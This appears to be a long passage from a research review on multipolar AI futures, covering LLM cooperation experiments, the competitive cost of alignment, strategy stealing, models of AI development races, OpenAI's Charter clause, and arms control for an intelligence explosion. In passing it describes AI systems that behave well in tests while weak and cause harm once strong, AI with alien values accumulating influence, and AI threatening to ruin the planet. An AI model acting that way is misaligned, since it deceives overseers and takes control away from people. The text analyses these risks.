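|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their past moves | 0.32 | not measured |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts that attach payments to moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On the same scale, Foerster's ordinary learners would score 0.02 and his exact LOLA agents 0.94, although both faced only copies of themselves in a single game. So language models can reciprocate without a special learning rule, and competition strengthened their reciprocity when the game's rules rewarded it. The weak result with changing partners is more worrying for a world of many AI systems. Giving the models a longer record that included their partners' earlier partners lowered the score further, to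 0.23.

Models can also cooperate for no strategic reason. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 units between them. If they fell short, they would lose all their remaining units with probability p. Contributing a fair share leaves each player with 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves 40(1 − p) on average, so the group has a higher expected payoff from contributing only if p is above one half. Four of the five models contributed roughly a fair share at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when the risk was zero. Several could identify which choice had the higher expected payoff but hardly changed their contributions.

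Huynh's results differ from Tewolde's partly because of the instructions. Huynh's standard prompt gave players no personal goal and said that the group "must" reach its target. When the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk. No model consistently found the best response to partners with fixed strategies. In mixed groups, players who had each paid exactly their share often missed the target because one agent stopped paying in the last round.

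## Whether well-aligned AI can keep up with its rivals

Agents that cooperate may still fall behind agents that care only about growth. An AI system that serves human interests has the same problem if serving them takes time or money that a less careful rival saves. From 2004 on, Bostrom and the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano differed on how large this disadvantage would be and whether anything short of a singleton could overcome it.

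### Selection against what people value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined a society of uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload with accounts to do can rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping the skill itself, and can then rent modules for language and for running its own life. Uploads that keep all their faculties enjoy using them but are less efficient than their competitors. The result could be a civilisation without consciousness, as he warned again in *Superintelligence*. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

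Bostrom called agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and still pursue such things for their own sake. Rivals might take these agents' property until the agents died out. Or the agents might keep everything they owned while rivals claimed the rest of the universe, so that the agents' share of all wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom considered this second outcome a disaster too, because of what the eudaemonic agents could have done with those resources.

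Bostrom proposed that a government change the incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind people value. But a country that did so alone would grow more slowly than its neighbours, and selection would start again between countries. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. His argument depends on competition favouring these outcomes, and he saw no strong reason to think that it would or that it wouldn't.

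### Expanding first and spending later

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents put themselves at a disadvantage by pursuing their values while they are still competing. Shulman pointed out in 2012 that they could wait until the competition is over. Suppose two civilisations start colonising space at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other only wants to spread. The first can send out the same self-copying probes as the second, with an added instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to expand.

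The instruction adds very little to a probe's load. A probe already needs an enormous amount of navigational and technical data, so a few more directives might add a billionth to it, and the data are a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman guessed that the extra load might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. While the pure expanders travelled 10 billion light years, probes carrying the instruction would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the random delays caused by meteorites or uneven distances between stars.

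Even a handicap this small would be decisive if the race went on forever. But the race has to end, because the expansion of the universe puts galaxies more than a few billion light years away out of reach.

Shulman's estimate covers the disadvantage of having good values, and assumes somebody has already built machines that hold them reliably. Bostrom agreed that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect. He was more doubtful about minds that learn, improve themselves and exchange parts, because their goals could change in ways nobody predicted. The plan also requires latecomers to be able to keep what they have claimed. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi says Shulman's is the earliest argument of this kind he knows of, and treats it as depending on defenders having a strong advantage. If attack is easier than defence, a civilisation that stops arming itself to enjoy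 life may soon lose what it holds.

Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that natural selection does not favour selfishness as such. An agent that wants a happy universe has as much reason to survive and gather resources as one that wants copies of itself. Selection instead favours patience, because agents that care about the distant future invest while others consume. He thought animals were a poor guide here because they rarely plan far ahead and cannot choose their offspring's values, whereas machines might do both.

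One reader replied that machines with stable values and long-range plans might be too inefficient to survive among rivals built differently, even if they could do well as a singleton. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) makes a similar point: those who do not put reproduction first must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of the future. A patient altruist can answer that it does put expansion first for now, but only if it really can postpone everything else, which few people do. Another reply, *Should we expect the future to be good?*, expresses doubt that people with good values will have outsized influence, and that they would succeed in making the future go well if they had it.

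### Christiano's world of many AI systems

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), Christiano predicted that growth would speed up at least tenfold and that wages would fall very far. Both ideas also feature in Hanson's speculation about an economy of copied human minds. Christiano did not expect either change to come in a single jump, or one machine to take over suddenly. He also predicted that human values would no longer be the only goals steering society, an effect he called more speculative and more important than the other two.

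Christiano's example was PepsiCo. The company now depends on human workers and is legally bound to its shareholders, so it cannot pursue a mission that no human cares about, but an automated PepsiCo might. People could try to keep control of such firms, but Christiano pointed to the scale of the task: a minority of 7 billion humans would be managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, or more than a thousand each. AI systems left alone would outnumber and outperform those under close management. Humans could gradually lose their influence even if nobody attacked anyone.

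*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) starts from a deliberately naive model in which whoever owns 1 percent of the world's resources reinvests them and still owns 1 percent later. The model fails today mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation. By Christiano's figures, someone with 1 percent of all capital receives only about 0.3 percent of world output, because most output goes to wages. Owners also die, pay taxes and hire managers whose goals differ from theirs. If machines do all the work, the owner of 1 percent of the machines also receives 1 percent of the income that would have gone to wages, and can give new machines the same goals as the old ones. Early shares could then last for a very long time, including any share held by machines with alien values.

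### The price of alignment

Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operators if it tries to do what they want. In 2016 he urged researchers to prepare for "prosaic" AI, human-level systems built with known methods and no new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of such systems being built at more than 10 percent. Developers would know how to train such a system to maximise profit, but not how to make it pursue its owners' real interests. They could agree to use only weakened systems that they could control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else.

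Christiano's *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) lists three requirements for a solution. It should be competitive, secure against adversaries, and able to keep working as AI improves. To be competitive, an aligned system should be about as capable and efficient as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. It should not need much more data or computing power, and the alignment method should not forbid particular techniques. Christiano would count a method as a success if the fraction of resources spent on alignment fell towards zero as systems became more powerful.

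One of Christiano's reasons was intellectual discipline. Researchers can usually tell whether a method puts its users at a disadvantage, but they find it very hard to tell how large the disadvantage will be, so they can easily persuade themselves that it will be tolerable. His other reason was political. By default, whoever accepted the greatest risk of catastrophe would have the most efficient systems. Regulation might prevent this within a country, but a country that slowed its own industry could fall behind a less cautious one. Christiano thought society would accept some disadvantage for the sake of safety, but that the necessary agreement would become harder to reach as the disadvantage grew.

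This requirement turns part of technical alignment research into mitigation work. A method that makes an AI safe but halves its speed may be good enough for a project with no serious competitors, but among many competitors it works only if they all accept the same handicap. The 2017 post therefore meets the three conditions set out earlier. It also makes it harder to count the research in this field, because the same algorithm could help one project or many, and often only the insistence on a small loss of performance shows which case its inventor had in mind.

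The standard may be too high. A reader of the post objected that researchers could spend years looking for a method that meets it, without finding one or proving that none exists, when a less perfect method would have been safe enough in practice. There is also reason to doubt that an aligned AI can fully match its unaligned rivals. It has to consult people or work out what they want, and its makers must protect the systems that do this from attack, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips needs no such systems.

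### The strategy-stealing argument

The best-known statement of the hope behind this research is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano assumes that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources and aligned AI can also do. The name comes from a proof that the second player has no winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

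Suppose aligned owners hold 90 percent of all resources and an unaligned AI holds 10 percent. The owners can be divided into nine groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can copy the AI's best strategy, the AI should do no better on average than any of them, and the owners should keep about 90 percent. This argument gives a reason for the shares to stay constant, as they do in the naive model of 2014. The 2019 post was published after the cut-off for mitigation work, but the idea behind it predates the cut-off.

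The argument fails if alignment slows growth. In the table, resources start at 100 units. The aligned owners' resources grow by 10 percent a year, while their rivals' grow by 20 percent.

| Years | Aligned owners | Rivals | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 233 | 62 | 79% |
| 25 | 975 | 954 | 51% |
| 50 | 10,565 | 91,004 | 10% |

The aligned owners never lose anything they have, and after 50 years they are more than a hundred times richer. But they have become a small minority in the way Bostrom feared.

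If alignment used up only a tenth of the yearly return, so that the owners grew by 18 percent, the shares would take about 131 years to become equal. If the owners instead grew by 10 percent in the first year and the gap between their growth rate and their rivals' then halved every year, their share would settle at about 88 percent. This is why Christiano cared whether the cost of alignment falls towards zero. A permanent handicap was tolerable for Shulman's probes because it was tiny and the race was finite, but nobody has shown that either is true of competition between AI systems on Earth.

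Even if alignment generally puts AI at little competitive disadvantage, it can still fail for the goals that matter. Strategy stealing works only if AI is about as good at pursuing what its owners want as it is at pursuing anything else. Profit is easy to measure, but success at maintaining law and order or helping people understand their own values is not, so training may produce AI that is much better at making money than at these other tasks. Its owners could then make a great deal of money with little good help in deciding what to use it for.

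The owners are another weak point. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argued in the comments on the 2019 post that an AI which defers to its user will inherit the user's mistakes, and that people may be unable to understand the subtle strategies they need to steal. Christiano answered that the AI should gather flexible influence on the user's behalf and keep the user in control, as the user would want after reflection. Dai thought this blurred the distinction between following narrow instructions, which is safer, and pursuing broad aims, which is more competitive.

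Christiano accepted that some people might not compete at all, or might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought it was a good idea at the time. He also accepted that an AI which cares more about the distant future than people do would gain from its patience, though he expected this to happen only once. If owners with 90 of 100 units spent half of theirs immediately, they would have 45 of the remaining 55. Their share would fall from 90 to 82 percent, but this loss would not compound as a difference in growth rates does.

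### Conflict between equals

An owner can keep their share of the total and still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two owners with equally capable, perfectly aligned AI systems can copy each other's strategies and both defect. Their shares stay equal, but each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. Strategy stealing doesn't determine how much of the total survives a war or a broken agreement, so the problems of bargaining and commitment remain.

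Some strategies are also impossible to copy. An AI that does not need the planet to be habitable can threaten to ruin it, but its human rivals cannot make the same threat without endangering themselves.

Bostrom thought the eudaemonic agents might survive a general war. They would be on different sides, and if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some would belong to the winning coalition. But he expected such a war to be destructive and risky, and the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton anyway.

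Assadi, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has since examined what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although humanity never chose this.

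He identifies three things that might stop such a process: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a defensive advantage large enough to let a society ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

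With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the minimum is 21 percent. A 10 percent chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would reduce it to about 19 percent. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers and leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be. He wants to show that only someone very confident about at least one of the three can dismiss the possibility.

Assadi does not include aligned AI on his list. He thinks it could help, because machines that do not age and can be restored to an earlier state might preserve a society's values indefinitely and enforce its rules. But machines that faithfully serve competing owners do not by themselves end the competition. Assadi is also not convinced that advanced AI systems will coordinate easily, since a large neural network may be no more transparent to itself than a human brain is.

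## Models of races between AI developers

A developer that fears losing a race to build powerful AI may skip safety tests, and its rivals may then skip theirs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. It was first published as an FHI report and then as a journal article in 2016. Several later models of AI races build on it.

### Capability, safety and enmity

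In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

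The number µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, this rarely changes who wins, but if µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake a careful leader.

### A race between two teams

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back if

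(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the follower, and overtaking is worth slightly less than 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the follower does not overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 and letting the leader win only 0.24, so the follower would overtake. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

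Both teams would do better if both took full precautions. With enmity of 0.6, the leader would still win and get 1 instead of 0.5, while the follower would get 0.4 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then overtake the leader by lowering its safety level to just below 0.7, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to almost 0.7. The race is therefore a social dilemma much like the prisoner's dilemma.

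When the teams are evenly matched (Δ = 0), the formula gives a safety level of 0 for any enmity above 0. Either team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If no team knows even its own capability, all choose the same safety level s. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But it also adds risk to the wins the team would have had anyway, 1/n of the time, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If that value is above 1, the teams choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams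 are more careful.

The table shows the average chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas.

| µ | Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

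Risk rises with enmity and falls as capability becomes more important. Extra teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are less likely than two to be all weak.

The claim in the paper's abstract that information increases the danger is true when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing something, but knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as the first row shows. Knowing everyone's capability reduces the pressure to skimp on safety when teams are far apart and increases it when they are close. When skill matters a great deal, close races cause most of the remaining danger, so public information is the riskiest.

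These results suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Teams could merge, build trust, share discoveries or agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. Funders could favour approaches to AI in which recklessness brings little advantage. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high, though they noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The case for secrecy is the weakest of these, because it depends on exactly how the race works.

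Racing causes large losses even for the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which studies a promise by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits, includes a formula for a team's average payoff before anyone knows who is ahead. With two teams, µ = 1, enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, each team gets 0.44 on average, compared with the 0.75 each would get under full safety.

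### A race with one winner

The model ends when the first AI is built, so the losers never bargain with the winner, threaten it or build AI systems of their own. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of a disaster, and a disaster hurts every team equally. The model represents everything that happens after the race with one number, the payoff of 1 − e that the losers get if the winner succeeds.

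*Racing to the Precipice* is only a borderline case of mitigation work, because it models the race to build a dominant AI rather than a world with many powerful AI systems. Its remedies might still help in a multipolar world, but the model cannot be used to estimate how much, because being first would be worth less there and every developer's mistakes could cause harm.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed two of these assumptions. The first change was to let luck affect who wins. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

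exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65 percent of the time if m is 6, and 99.8 percent of the time if m is 60. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/e), as in the 2013 model.

Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. It also changes how information affects risk. In an example with enmity of 0.9, publicly known capabilities are riskier than private ones only when m is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a low m to the early years of nuclear research, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons and physicists still published key results. The comparison is loose, because nobody can measure m for a real race.

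They also consider a case more relevant to a world of many AI systems, in which the loser's precautions affect the risk too, as they would if both states tested the technology. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution while the benefit depends on both, so both become less careful and the danger is greater. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two states' precautions matter equally, each chooses 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless full safety was already worthwhile).

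Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the race as many rounds of development. Reckless teams move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Only the reckless team is harmed. In a version described in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams also share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team caught ignoring safety gets nothing from it that round. Suppose the market is worth 6, precautions cost 1 and recklessness doubles a team's speed. Two careful teams get 2 each. A reckless team facing a careful one gets 4 if it isn't caught, so recklessness has the higher expected payoff for that round if the chance of detection is below one half.

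Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let states wait until they understand a technology better. In their model, a follower that is fairly capable and very hostile to the leader will gamble on a risky technology, and the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. This reverses the 2013 result that races are most dangerous when the competitors are level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds experimental support for the danger of falling behind.

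Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state uses a weak version of a technology, which has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, because the powerful version has a 40 percent chance. If research halves the powerful version's risk, the state may switch to it, and the risk the state takes rises from 5 to 20 percent.

### Racing models in 2025 and 2026

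Models differ on whether fear of disaster can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two sides that each worry about the other deploying first. A catastrophe would hurt both sides no matter which one caused it, so its severity doesn't affect whether either side waits, and both race. In the 2013 model, fear of disaster restrains the follower, because the follower can win only by being less careful than the leader.

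*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model with more hopeful results. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the fastest possible development, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. In one equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance above the safe level and then pauses until the safe level or its rival catches up. If the firms are tied and not too far above the safe level, both pause. At intermediate levels of danger, both this pattern and permanent racing are equilibria, so which one occurs can depend on the firms' expectations. Faster safety progress makes pausing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not remove the racing equilibrium.

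*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two further results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which supports the 2013 warning about extra teams. Fudenberg and Koh found that a pause is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The case for secrecy is therefore weak if developers must repeatedly decide whether to hold back, because each needs some idea of what its rivals are doing.

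All these models assume that developers can weigh the value of caution in advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that much safety research is finding out how risky a system is. A race leaves less time for that work at each level of capability, and draws human and AI labour away from it. Developers in a race may therefore misjudge the risk that the models assume they know.

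### Openness and the language of racing

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers how sharing research affects the race. Bostrom thought openness would mostly be beneficial in the short term, and that openness about safety methods and goals would probably remain beneficial after that. He found openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities more worrying, because it could keep rivals so close together when advanced AI arrived that a developer who used any safety method that took extra time would lose the race.

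In the two-team formula, if enmity is 0.6 and sharing code reduces the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.17. But sharing code would also make it harder for one developer to dominate the rest. Someone who wants power to stay divided may therefore have to accept the lower safety of a closer race, unless enmity also falls.

Enmity between developers depends partly on how people talk about AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing, because it could encourage developers to cut corners and make governments less willing to cooperate. They distinguished this danger from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it, and urged researchers to present AI as a shared project for the common good. Politicians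 were already using harsher language. In 2017 Vladimir Putin declared that whoever led in AI would "be the ruler of the world".

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an episode that lends the warning some support. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States built up its own force quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The race was partly a response to a Soviet lead that did not exist, and both Khrushchev's boast and mistaken American intelligence estimates contributed to it.

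However, avoiding the word "race" does not remove the incentives. Rivals competing for a large prize may cut corners even if all their public statements are friendly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an actual race between the United States and China would promote secrecy and could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

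In April 2018 OpenAI, founded to spread the benefits of AI widely, published a Charter promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

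In the two-team example, such a promise would help both sides. If the follower could commit to not overtaking, the leader could raise its safety from 0.5 to 1. The follower's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 even if its enmity stayed the same, and it might gain even more by assisting the leader. But the promise works only if the leader believes it, and the follower could get almost 0.7 by breaking it once the leader had slowed down.

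The Charter gives a leading developer limited reason to believe that OpenAI would stop competing with it. OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and how close they are, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The clause also doesn't apply if OpenAI is ahead or distrusts the leading developer.

Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, made keeping the clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. According to Tech Brew's summary of *New Yorker* reporting, he discovered as the deal was closing that Microsoft could veto any such merger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes his reaction: "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". OpenAI nevertheless cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

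The promise gained some official backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and Delaware News (2025) announced a similar commitment. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), welcomed this as a renewal of the clause, but added that the clause was not legally binding because it was not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

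In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (2026), without the clause. He did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact in late June. Euronews (2026) overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this commits OpenAI to much less than stopping work to help a rival.

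Developers have since discussed slowing down together. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development, and Altman supported him. OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Four consumers then sued the three companies and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Their proposal would restrain every developer but keep them competing, whereas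 the Charter's clause would have reduced the number of competitors.

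## Arms control and verified agreements over an intelligence explosion

Rivals can rely on a promise to slow down only if they can check that the others are keeping it. States have long used arms control treaties to address this problem with weapons. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked whether treaties could also work for advanced AI. Some enthusiasts for rapid progress had argued that competition between jurisdictions would defeat regulation, just as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Shulman looked at how AI differs from nuclear weapons. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison in a draft for a book about the intelligence explosion.

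### Why states would want a treaty

Shulman and Armstrong did not expect AI weapons such as drones to upset the balance between great powers, because a state that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They were more worried about how fast technology would advance during an intelligence explosion. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. A state that started an intelligence explosion even a few months before its rivals might be many generations of technology ahead by the time they started their own. A lead that large might let it safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which a single new generation of weapons is unlikely to do.

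This argument depends on how fast capability grows, as the earlier example of a three-month lead showed. Shulman later told 80,000 Hours that once AI might undermine nuclear deterrence or take over, it could matter enormously whether developers had six months to make it safe or only two.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that developing it could itself cause a catastrophe. Manhattan Project scientists did consider whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. According to James Hughes's *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), the physicist Arthur Compton suggested that losing the war to the Nazis would be better than accepting a chance of three in a million or more of this happening. Calculations showed the danger was negligible, so nobody had to make that choice. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that history offers little evidence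 about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk.

Some researchers thought a race between states to build powerful AI would increase the risk of accidents. More computing power would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, but people could then no longer supervise them in detail. Some systems might behave well in tests while weak and cause great harm once strong. The states most optimistic or careless about these risks would be the most likely to take the lead. An accident would hurt everyone, while most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner.

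A state that starts an intelligence explosion endangers all the others, whether it loses control of its AI or uses it to dominate them, so every state has a reason to want the others bound by an agreement. By contrast, nuclear deterrence has been stable, so one more nuclear power is a limited threat. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. They doubted that governments would ban AI without strong evidence of a very high near-term risk, because its benefits were too large. They had in mind an agreement to slow development, require stricter safety measures and share the benefits among all powers. But states would be tempted to break such a treaty to gain the military advantage it was meant to prevent.

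### Why a treaty would be hard to enforce

A nuclear weapons programme needs rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every member state, which the draft called "incredibly intrusive". The 2009 paper suggested that lie detection and other advanced methods might make this easier, but governments might not tolerate them.

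Inspectors might find a secret project too late. States can punish a nuclear treaty violation after the fact, but a state that had secretly started an intelligence explosion might already be strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

As an invented example, suppose a state would gain 100 by cheating successfully and lose 50 if punished, both compared with complying. Inspectors have a 90 percent chance of discovering the project eventually, but only a 50 percent chance of doing so early, before the state may be too strong to punish. If late punishment still works, cheating is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 on average, so the treaty deters it. If only early punishment works, cheating is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 on average, so the state does better by breaking the treaty.

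Shulman and Armstrong hoped that early AI systems might make enforcement easier. If these systems caused no catastrophe but gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on. But this plan requires somebody to win the first stage of the race, so it offers little to states that fear losing, and the result might be hard to distinguish from a singleton.

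### What other writers wanted to inspect

Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, was responding to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy had urged the world to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and AI. Hughes agreed about the danger but thought a ban was impossible because the technologies were too useful and states would need them for defence. He wanted international agencies that could inspect research and enforce rules with economic sanctions or, if necessary, military force.

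The precedents Hughes described were discouraging. The United States and Russia had refused to allow "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear facilities in the arms reduction treaties of the early 1990s, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system at all. Inspecting AI research would be harder still if, as Hughes believed, the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" to it. He suggested monitoring the world's computer networks instead. The groups that already fought computer viruses could work with law enforcement and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for AI with a will of its own, while others scanned scientific publications for dangerous lines of research. Network monitoring might detect an AI only once it was running, which could be too late if progress was as fast as Shulman and Armstrong feared.

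McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* that inspection would not work, and called verification of a global ban on AI a "nonstarter". He thought international institutions could not verify even a ban on nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes a few known technologies and a lot of infrastructure, but he believed that there were many routes to AI, and that people could do the research in a garage or on a college's budget. He also doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

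McGinnis wanted the US government to support research on "friendly" AI, which would not decide to harm people. Panels of scientists would award the grants, as they do for medical research, and the programme would start small. If friendly AI stayed ahead of other kinds, it could help people guard against them. McGinnis also wanted the United States to keep developing military AI, because he trusted it and other advanced industrial nations more than the rest of the world. Their rivals would be unlikely to share that view.

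Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, was less dismissive of arms control. He expected governments to eventually take over AI development, or at least to work closely with the leading companies. His ideas for avoiding a race included better verification, stronger international institutions, more trade and less nationalism. He mentioned a proposal for anytime, anywhere inspections of military nanotechnology, but did not say what inspectors should look for in AI research.

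Tomasik also cited Ted Greenwood's discouraging 1986 finding that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from pursuing a technological change it wanted and was able to pursue. Treaties had mostly limited how states used technology they already had. Tomasik thought a world government might offer the best hope, but he also wanted arms control that could work among today's nation states.

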